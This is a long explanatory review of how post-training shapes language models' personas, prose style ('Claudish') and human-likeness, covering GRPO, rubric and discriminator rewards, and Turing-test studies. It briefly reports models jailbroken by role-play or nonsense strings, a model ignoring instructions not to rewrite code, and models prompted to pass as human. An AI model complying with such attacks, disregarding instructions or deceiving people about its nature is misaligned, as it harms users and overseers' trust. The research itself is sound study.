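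To test whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues added it to two base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful professions such as therapist and consultant, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. This is good evidence that the assistant draws on human characters from pretraining. But the team took the axis from the post-trained models, so the result doesn't show that a base model already contains a complete assistant.

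The axis also helps explain why a model's manner can slip during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's position well. Models that had drifted away were more likely to answer harmful requests, but the role they played also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

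Lu and colleagues limited the drift by setting a minimum value $\tau$ for the position along the axis. With $v$ now standing for the axis, scaled to length 1, they adjusted the activations $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 when the model is at 2 and nothing when it is at 6. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

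### What the persona account does not explain

Models sometimes make mistakes that no likely character would make. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 before correcting itself in the same reply. Strings of near-nonsense can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still portraying the assistant, but badly, as an author might get the science wrong when writing a scientist. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to disprove, because almost any strange answer could count as a bad portrayal.

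A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection, that Marks and colleagues could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed harmless after training on such code might also have seemed to support the theory. The reply was that the training examples looked unusually suspicious, and that the theory requires only that malicious behaviour rise from its starting level. The critic still thought many of the flaws were ordinary beginners' mistakes, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, and argued that surprising predictions made before an experiment would be worth much more than explanations afterwards.

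The theory also does not predict why goblins in particular multiplied. A playful character might well use creature metaphors, but it could have used many other images. The Nerdy reward and the recycled examples explain the choice of goblins more directly. In addition, not all representations in a post-trained model come from pretraining, and Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find the inherited ones more often because they are easier to interpret.

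They also leave open whether the account will hold as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. A small amount of post-training may mostly select and adjust a character already present in the pretraining text. In the same discussion, another reader predicted that enough training on difficult tasks would gradually distort that character until it no longer resembled anyone in that text.

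## What reasoning training does to prose

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could distort an assistant's prose as well as its character, because the reward does not depend on how clearly the model explains a correct answer. Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before answering, and habits that form in the reasoning may also appear in the answer for the user.

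### How a correct answer earns credit

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a score $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group to calculate the answer's advantage:

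$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage.

Suppose the problem is to find when a 95-minute train journey starting at 14:50 ends. The table shows four invented answers, whose scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

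| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:25." | 1 | +1 |
| "Minute-sum overflow, hour carry gated on 60: 16:25." | 1 | +1 |
| "The train arrives at 15:45." | 0 | −1 |
| "The train arrives at 16:45." | 0 | −1 |

The first answer is clear and the second is barely readable jargon, but training rewards both equally. If all four answers had been correct, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group, even if some of the answers were hard to read.

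A writing habit that doesn't affect correctness should appear about equally often in right and wrong answers, so on average, training should not strengthen or weaken it much. Chance differences between groups of answers can still make the habit more or less common, and the reward does nothing to correct this drift. A penalty for moving away from a reference model, like the one in RLHF, can limit the drift, though some developers leave it out. Training steadily reinforces a habit that helps the model reach correct answers, even if it makes the text harder for people to read.

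### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an early example of how such a reward can affect prose. DeepSeek trained it in 2025 by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without any SFT. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed several languages in one response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the mixing to the base model's pretraining text, which was in many languages but especially English and Chinese. The reward for correct answers did nothing to discourage the mixing. Ai2 later used the same training approach for Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which kept most of the base model's variety.

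DeepSeek corrected this in the next model, R1, by adding back much of the training that R1-Zero had skipped. The team first used SFT on thousands of reasoning examples written in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these were R1-Zero's own reasoning, which the team had filtered and human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. A second round of SFT included writing and other tasks without checkable answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning used learned reward models for general requests.

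*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's admission that the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" while making the text more readable. Switching languages may have helped the model solve problems, or the extra reward may have competed with the one for correct answers. Improving readability did not always hurt performance, though, since DeepSeek also found that starting with the readable examples gave better results than R1-Zero had achieved.

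### Copying reasoning and practising it

Many developers teach reasoning through SFT on another model's written reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this with reinforcement learning by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on the same mathematics problems in three ways. Two versions learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's reasoning included and one without it. The third was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded only for correct answers.

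The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and on four tests that need little reasoning, which cover conversation, instruction following, common sense and hallucination.

| Version | Mathematics | Tests that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| SFT with the teacher's reasoning | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| SFT without the teacher's reasoning | 32.3% | 29.0% |
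| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 53.2% |

Both SFT versions got better at mathematics but worse at the other tasks. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about things such as length and format. Their scores on it fell from 69.2 per cent to about 42, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0. The study measured accuracy, not tone, but a user who asks for three short paragraphs would notice the difference.

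Some of the lost accuracy probably came from a change in how the models answered. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains invented information, the version trained to copy the reasoning scored 2.3 per cent. Random guessing between yes and no would score about 50 per cent, so the model was probably failing to answer in the form the test required. The SFT data also contained only mathematics, whereas most commercial recipes mix mathematics with ordinary conversation.

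Huan and colleagues also looked at which words became more likely. Reinforcement learning mainly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while SFT affected many kinds of word, including some irrelevant to the task. They attribute the difference in scores to this wider change and to larger shifts in the model's internal activity. The second explanation is doubtful. On the tests that need little reasoning, internal activity shifted almost as much in the reinforcement learning version (36.9 units) as in the version that copied reasoning (38.2 units), yet their scores were 32 points apart.

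In this experiment, copying another model's reasoning disturbed ordinary answers far more than practising with a verifiable reward did. But training on mathematics does not necessarily make a model good at conversation. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen found in *Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (2025) that open reasoning models trained on mathematics did worse than standard instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a set of varied requests from real users.

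### "Claudish"

In 2026 users began to complain about a dense, clipped English that they nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. They noticed it most in coding agents, models that work on a program over many steps. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary in very short statements about complicated relationships. Typical expressions include "gated on", "load-bearing" and "byte-identical". For example, an agent might report, "Release gated on the migration; retry path is load-bearing." This means the team can't release the program until it has moved the database, and it mustn't remove the code that repeats failed requests.

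*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measured how often 14 models use constructions that earlier experiments linked to slower or more difficult reading. The models held conversations, fixed bugs in real software projects and wrote school essays. The table gives some of the study's examples, with plainer wording added for comparison.

| Construction | Example | Plainer wording |
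|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "So yes - calendar it." | Put it in your calendar. |
| Thing as the subject of a verb for living beings | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | The conversation keeps returning to the same point. |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Something that makes music for horror films |
| Rare sequence of words | "verified red against the original" | I ran the tests on the original code, and they failed. |

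The team also counted clauses that leave out an optional "that" or "which", and measured the distance between grammatically linked words. All nine recent large models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers, used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often made things the subjects of verbs normally used for living beings. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, put linked words further apart and left out "that" or "which" more often.

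Clark and colleagues compared the models' conversational text with film and television subtitles, which are an imperfect match for a chatbot's explanations. They therefore also machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after this, the model probably could have said the same thing without it. The recent models' text lost many of its rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs and clauses without "that". Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, but it had little or no effect on the measures of rare wording for two older Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model.

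Within the Olmo 3 family, the effects were smallest in the base model, larger in Instruct, and largest in Think, whose results resembled those of the large commercial models. This is consistent with reasoning training causing the effects, but Think was not trained from Instruct, and its SFT examples came from other reasoning models. Think may therefore have copied much of this style from those examples rather than developed it through training with a verifiable reward.

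### Why the style might arise

Clark and colleagues suggest that people's language has to suit human memory and attention, while RLVR rewards a model for solving problems whether or not anyone can follow what it writes. If the model has limited space or is penalized for length, training may favour denser text. They could not test this on a commercial model during its training, so they ran a small experiment.

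Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct versions, usually one with an optional word such as "that" and one without it. The reward included a length penalty of varying strength. When there was no penalty for diverging from the reference model, the model almost always chose the shorter version in every run, even with the weakest length penalty. People vary their choice according to context. The model's preference for the shorter version also spread to phrases absent from the training, such as "sure that" and "so that", but to only one of four less similar constructions.

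GRPO's formula may help explain why a weak penalty had such a strong effect. Suppose all four sentences in a group are correct, two have 10 tokens, two have 11, and each token lowers the score by 0.01. The scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89. Their standard deviation is only 0.005, so dividing by it produces advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those that separated right from wrong in the train example. This explanation applies only if the experiment used a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, since some variants don't.

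A model can drift when the reward ignores a choice. In the runs with no length penalty, the model ended up using the shorter version anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the random starting conditions. In the runs with a length penalty, adding a penalty for diverging from the reference model slowed the shift to the shorter version but did not prevent it.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that such a penalty caused Claudish, which involves much more than leaving out "that". Human raters have tended to reward longer answers, so Clark and colleagues think RLVR is a more plausible source of compression than RLHF.

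Long agent tasks may add to the pressure to compress. An agent that spends hours on a program writes notes between its actions, and these notes stay in the text it processes at each later step. The model is the main reader of them, and shorter notes leave more room for the task. If training rewards only the finished program, it does little to make the model switch to fuller prose in its final report to the user. Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in single-turn school essays than in conversations and coding sessions of about twelve turns. They speculate that long exchanges require more compression, but the essays also differ from the other tasks in subject and formality.

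Preference training is another possible cause. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) wonders whether millions of small choices by raters produced Claude's short, punchy sentences, but doubts that most people prefer them, since centuries of competition among writers did not produce that style. The post also describes GPT-5's prose as more normal and says that models trained partly on Claude's output, such as Kimi K3, sound like Claude. If that is right, reasoning training does not inevitably produce the style, and distillation can spread it to models that would not otherwise have developed it.

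Readers may also be tired of the style rather than unable to understand it. Deng points out that most of the expressions already existed in technical fields, and that they stand out because Claude uses and combines them so often. Someone who easily understands "load-bearing" can still find it irritating the fortieth time in a week. Juzek and Ward had already suspected that readers react similarly to words such as "delve". Deng also says that the style becomes easy to follow with practice, and admits that he describes things as "byte-identical" himself.

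Clark and colleagues counted constructions and did not test readers, so their results cannot show whether the style is hard to understand or just irritating. An experiment could test this by giving people who rarely use AI the same technical report in Claudish and in plain English. If the style is hard to understand, they should read the Claudish version more slowly and make more mistakes about its contents. If the complaints come mostly from overexposure, these readers should have little trouble with it.

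### Clearer models in late 2026

Newer Claude models seem easier to read. Clark and colleagues made 21 comparisons of how much Claude Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 5, used various difficult constructions in different tasks. Opus 5.5 used them less in 19 of the comparisons, but the difference was clearly larger than the margin of error in only eight.

*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes a similar result from the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 topics. Graphite measured how far each model's overall word choice differed from people's, and Opus 5 scored 0.064 while Opus 5.5 scored 0.052. But Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did. These figures measure overuse, so they are more relevant to how irritating readers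 find the prose than to how well they understand it.

Claude Fable, which Anthropic offers for its customers' hardest tasks, has also become easier to understand. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, called the original Fable hard to understand but found that version 5.1 wrote at a lower school reading level than Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that testers found both models clearer than earlier versions. Anthropic was summarizing impressions of its own product, but its report agrees with the trend that outsiders had seen in other Claude models.

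Users may still need to ask for clarity. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on making the reports that follow long tasks easier to read. It also says that the setting for how much the model thinks barely affects reply length, and advises developers to control length and tone through the prompt. None of these sources identifies the change in training that made the newer models clearer.

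### Reasoning about ordinary requests

Bhaskar and colleagues train models to reason before answering ordinary requests, which is one way to keep the benefits of reasoning without training only on mathematics. In their method, called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, the model writes its reasoning and then its answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer. They used about 7,500 requests from real conversations, and most of their models first learned the format through SFT on examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

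The study used 40 training runs to compare models that reasoned with otherwise similar models that answered directly. The table shows the GRPO results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other language models graded the answers. The chat column averages three tests, one of which allows negative scores.

| Starting model | Chat, direct | Chat, with reasoning | Creative writing, direct | Creative writing, with reasoning |
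|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base, after SFT | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 base, after SFT | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, after SFT | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, after SFT | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base, no SFT | 9.8 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 base, no SFT | 23.5 | 29.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Reasoning raised the chat score in all six comparisons and raised the creative writing score by a smaller amount in five. Most of the improvement in creative writing came from training without reasoning. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 55.0 in creative writing before this training, 78.5 after SFT on Gemini's answers without the reasoning, and 83.6 after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Adding reasoning raised the score by only another 0.7.

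The method also brings back the weaknesses of a reward model, including any bias toward length or lists. It rewards the model for writing answers that people like, but the reward model does not score the reasoning, which could still be hard to read.

### Rubrics and reference answers

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with a list of requirements. For a complaint letter, the requirements might be that it states the problem, requests a refund and stays polite. A language model checks each item, and the results determine the reward. The developer can see what earns credit, but an item such as "explains the problem clearly" still depends on the model's subjective judgment.

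Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried to avoid a judge during training by taking the checks from good example answers. For each request, a language model picks out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each. A program then compares the keywords in the reference answer, $K_z^m$, with those in the new answer, $K_y^m$, for each of $M$ key points:

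$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m), \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both the reference and the new answer. If the reference has "delay, refund, Friday" and the new answer has "refund, delay, Friday", the LCS has two keywords, so that key point scores 2/3. Short programs check style, such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

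On five tests of open-ended requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model trained this way averaged 39.8. The same base model averaged 37.2 when trained with rubrics applied by a language model, 37.3 when trained with an ordinary reward model, and 36.3 after SFT on the same number of examples. Most of the advantage over the reward model came from two tests of following detailed instructions, where it gained 4.6 and 5.6 points. It gained 1.4 points or less on each of the other three tests.

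This is stronger evidence that the method teaches models to meet explicit requirements than that it improves their prose. The style checks cover features that a program can measure, and Jiang and colleagues rely on keywords for tone. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, so the method rewards a model for matching the length and layout of another model's answers.

### Rewarding resemblance to human writing

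Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used human work as the standard instead. They trained a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a person produced a given answer. The main model's reward is:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot D$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it seems. The discriminator keeps learning as the main model changes. If the main model starts to overuse a phrase, the discriminator can learn to recognise it, and using the phrase then lowers the reward.

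This would change the result of the train example. If the discriminator gives the clear correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the obscure correct answer 0.2, the four rewards are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76. Training now makes the obscure answer slightly less probable, even though it is correct.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to fix bugs in short programs. With ordinary RLVR, it often rewrote the whole program despite instructions not to. The new method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as much as RLVR did, and kept the changes nearly as small as human programmers' edits.

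Stories have no correct answer, so the first factor in the reward was whether a language model judged the new story better than a human one. After training on this judgment alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones, and about 30 per cent were overwritten. Training with the discriminator produced more varied stories that were closer to the human ones. It raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, slightly below the rate without the discriminator. GPT-5.5 judged the final comparisons, so the result does not show which stories human readers would prefer.

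A stronger penalty for diverging from the SFT model was less effective. It kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate. Damani and colleagues think this is because the penalty applies to one token at a time, while qualities such as tone depend on the whole text.

The discriminator can also learn to rely on the wrong features. When it received complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the main model's stories grew and shrank erratically during training. The team avoided this by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. Training can still be unstable, and the main model learns to match only the features that the discriminator receives. To use this method against Claudish, a developer would need many clearly written human technical reports, because a discriminator trained on obscure ones would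 reward obscurity.

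## Whether post-training makes models more or less human-like

Post-training mostly rewards answers that raters like or a program can check, whether or not a person would have written them. It can therefore make a model more or less human-like, depending on what "human-like" means. Post-trained models usually write less like people than base models do, and they are worse at predicting people's choices. But some can pass for a person in conversation if a prompt tells them what kind of person to imitate.

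### Writing like people

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with human authors. The researchers collected 12,000 texts in six categories, including academic papers, fiction, blogs and television scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's second passage. This keeps the subject and genre the same, unlike the 17-model probe study, which compared expository answers with a general sample of documents.

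A program measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary in writing by people and language models. The linguist Douglas Biber had used these features to distinguish kinds of English. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people. Its sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two. It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The tuned versions of Llama 3 also used both more often than people, while the base versions used most features at rates close to people's. Larger models' rates were no closer to people's than smaller models' were.

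Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuned models adapt their style to the genre less than people do. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors did, and used it in 23 per cent of its texts. The word would be unremarkable in a novel, but human authors rarely use it in a news report or an academic paper.

A simple classifier that added up the evidence from each feature could tell a base Llama model's text from a person's about 75 per cent of the time. For the tuned models, the figure was usually above 90 per cent. A classifier that also used combinations of features did better on the base models, so their text still differs from people's. Base models also tend to repeat themselves. One Llama text used the name Deborah 308 times.

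The test suits base models because it asks them to continue a text, which is what pretraining teaches them to do. Like other comparisons of finished models, it cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, although Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to "instruction tuning".

Tuned models also bring this style to other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising human essays cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31 to 56 per cent.

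A model can match people's average rates and still be less varied than people. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of news articles by people and base models, in which the human writers differed more from one another than from any of the models, which wrote like an average journalist. Sampling settings also affect how human-like a model's writing is. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text came very close to human style at a temperature of 1, but was among the worst models at 0, where a model always picks its most probable token.

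### Predicting people's choices

A model can also be human-like by behaving as people do, including making the same mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for made-up ones.

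The model reads the transcript of a participant's session and assigns a probability to each response the person gave. The score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of these responses, the same quantity used as the loss in instruction tuning. A lower score means better prediction.

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. They report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by an average of 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14, and models trained to process images by 0.07.

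These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two were equally good. But the base model was ahead in almost every comparison, and a researcher who used a tuned model to simulate participants could not remove a systematic error like this by simulating more of them.

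The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so tuned models may have improved more slowly at predicting people rather than become worse at it. The trend comes from a single developer's models.

### Why lower randomness is not enough

Post-trained models give less varied answers, which could by itself explain a worse score. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70 per cent has an average NLL of 0.61. One that gives A a probability of 99 per cent has a worse average NLL, 1.39, because it gives a probability of only 1 per cent to the answer that 30 per cent of people chose. Both models give A the higher probability, so both predict 70 per cent of the responses correctly.

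Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered models' accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of options. Greater certainty alone would not change accuracy, so post-training must have changed which response the models considered most likely. Greater certainty may still account for part of the gap.

The chat template is not the cause either, because the main results come from prompts without one, and adding one made the tuned models' predictions worse.

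The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models predict language well because they are models of human text, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. A model trained to solve such problems will favour the correct answer, 5 cents, and so fail to predict their answer. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by training models with and without such problems.

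Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, did not help. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, with no clear benefit even in experiments where people's behaviour is known to change with age. But the transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which may have been more informative than the description, so the result does not rule out a benefit for the first response in a session.

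### Training a model to behave more like people

Fine-tuning can also make a model more human-like. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, not the experimenters' instructions. The new parameters they trained amounted to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

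On participants held out of its training data, Centaur's average NLL was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability the model gives to a person's actual choice from 56 to 64 per cent. The effect size of this improvement was 0.20, which helps put the losses from ordinary post-training in scale. If scores in Psych-201 are about as spread out as these, a loss with an effect size of 0.11 would lower a probability of 56 per cent to about 52 per cent.

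Centaur also improved predictions by 0.28 on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. So whether fine-tuning makes a model less human-like depends on what the training rewards. Damani and colleagues' work with a discriminator supports the same conclusion for stories.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task, because the model keeps seeing what the person has done. Centaur was therefore also tested in three experiments where it saw its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game of choosing between two sources of reward, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

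*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because the model includes no mechanism for how people think. The paper also points out that such a model could learn almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it does not affect the narrower finding that training on human choices improves predictions of such choices.

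### Passing for a person

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Participants took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned, and each interrogator had five minutes to chat with both the person and the machine on a split screen.

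All the language models received a prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, the prompt also described the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. ELIZA is a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
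|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

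In a second experiment, the interrogators had longer, 15-minute conversations but still could not reliably identify the language models. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, and used the same persona. The interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of games, the Llama model in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

A model can beat real people at the Turing test because interrogators choose whoever best fits their idea of a human. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They often judged by style, such as a typo. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The human witnesses were not told to play an introverted teenager, and Jones and Bergen note that they might have matched the models if they had been.

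The test shows that post-trained models can appear human, but it included no base model, so it doesn't show whether post-training made them better at this. Post-training probably has opposing effects. It gives the model a default manner that people recognise as a chatbot's, but it also teaches the model to follow a prompt that asks for a different manner.

### When people miss the differences

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models fool people because AI text has become like human text or because people overlook the differences. Participants read a short story about a theme such as deception or irony, along with one human and one AI response to it. Some had to pick the human response and others the AI one. The researchers measured performance as $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the responses apart. They also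 trained a classifier on 12 features, including length, typos and punctuation.

| Measure | GPT-4 responses | GPT-5 responses |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the AI response ($d'$) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the human response ($d'$) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |

GPT-5's responses were closer to people's than GPT-4's were, partly because the difference in length had shrunk. But the classifier could still identify most of them, so the text contained information that people missed. GPT-5 itself scored above 2 on both tasks, far better than the human participants, by using clues such as denser punctuation and fewer typos. A model can therefore pass for a person even when its text is statistically different from human text.

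Success also depends on the setting. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked in groups, and the people could still identify the agents. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system in English to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for human speakers.

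### Whether people want a human-like manner

Users may not want an assistant to sound like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured human-like tone by asking whether a text sounds more like something a person said or something an object said. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the probability of the text $s$ with different openings:

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{“He said } s\text{”}) + P(\text{“She said } s\text{”})}{P(\text{“It said } s\text{”})}$$

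The measure gives "Hello!" a positive score and computer code a negative one. It captures the tone of an individual speaker rather than similarity to human writing in general, so an encyclopedia article could score low even if a person wrote it.

The models' answers scored lower than people's answers to the same prompts but higher than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues infer that post-training added the human-like tone. This would be the opposite of the change in Reinhart's study, but Cheng's team did not compare base and tuned models, and conversation is naturally more personal in tone than a web page.

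In five datasets of human and AI preferences, with over 400,000 examples, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average. The difference was small. Even in PRISM, where it was largest, the scores differed by about 0.04, equivalent to a 4 per cent change in the ratio of probabilities.

Tone may not have caused the preference either. When a user asked "how old are you?", raters rejected an answer that gave an age of 30 and preferred one explaining that it came from an AI. They could have rejected the first answer because it was false. In other pairs, the more human-like answer opened with a greeting or a question instead of giving the information the user had requested.

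Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to make a small Llama model sound less human, training it on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer had the lower score for human-like tone. Training on 500 randomly chosen pairs also lowered the model's tone score, though by less, so ordinary preference training may sometimes reduce human-like tone unintentionally.

People preferred the less human-like model's answers for 40 per cent of prompts and the original's for 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked the new model's directness, while others found the original friendlier and more engaging. For greetings, the data showed a slight preference for a more human-like tone, but it was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred more empathetic language for emotional support.

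The complaints after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 are further evidence that some users value a personal manner, though they do not show how many.

Users can also want some human qualities in a model but not others. One participant in Cheng's study disliked an AI implying that it was sorry, because an AI has no feelings. That person might still prefer ordinary human sentences to the noun-heavy prose that Reinhart and colleagues found. A developer could satisfy both preferences by training a model to write more like people but not to claim human feelings or experiences.

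## What problem-solving benchmarks and user votes say about style

A developer who wants a model to write plain sentences and make no claim to human feelings has to check whether training worked. Most published test scores are little help, because they come from problems with one correct answer or from code that must pass a set of tests. In the simplest case, a program or a language model extracts the final result $e(y)$ from an answer $y$ and compares it with the correct result $a$:

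$$s(y) = \mathbb{1}[e(y) = a]$$

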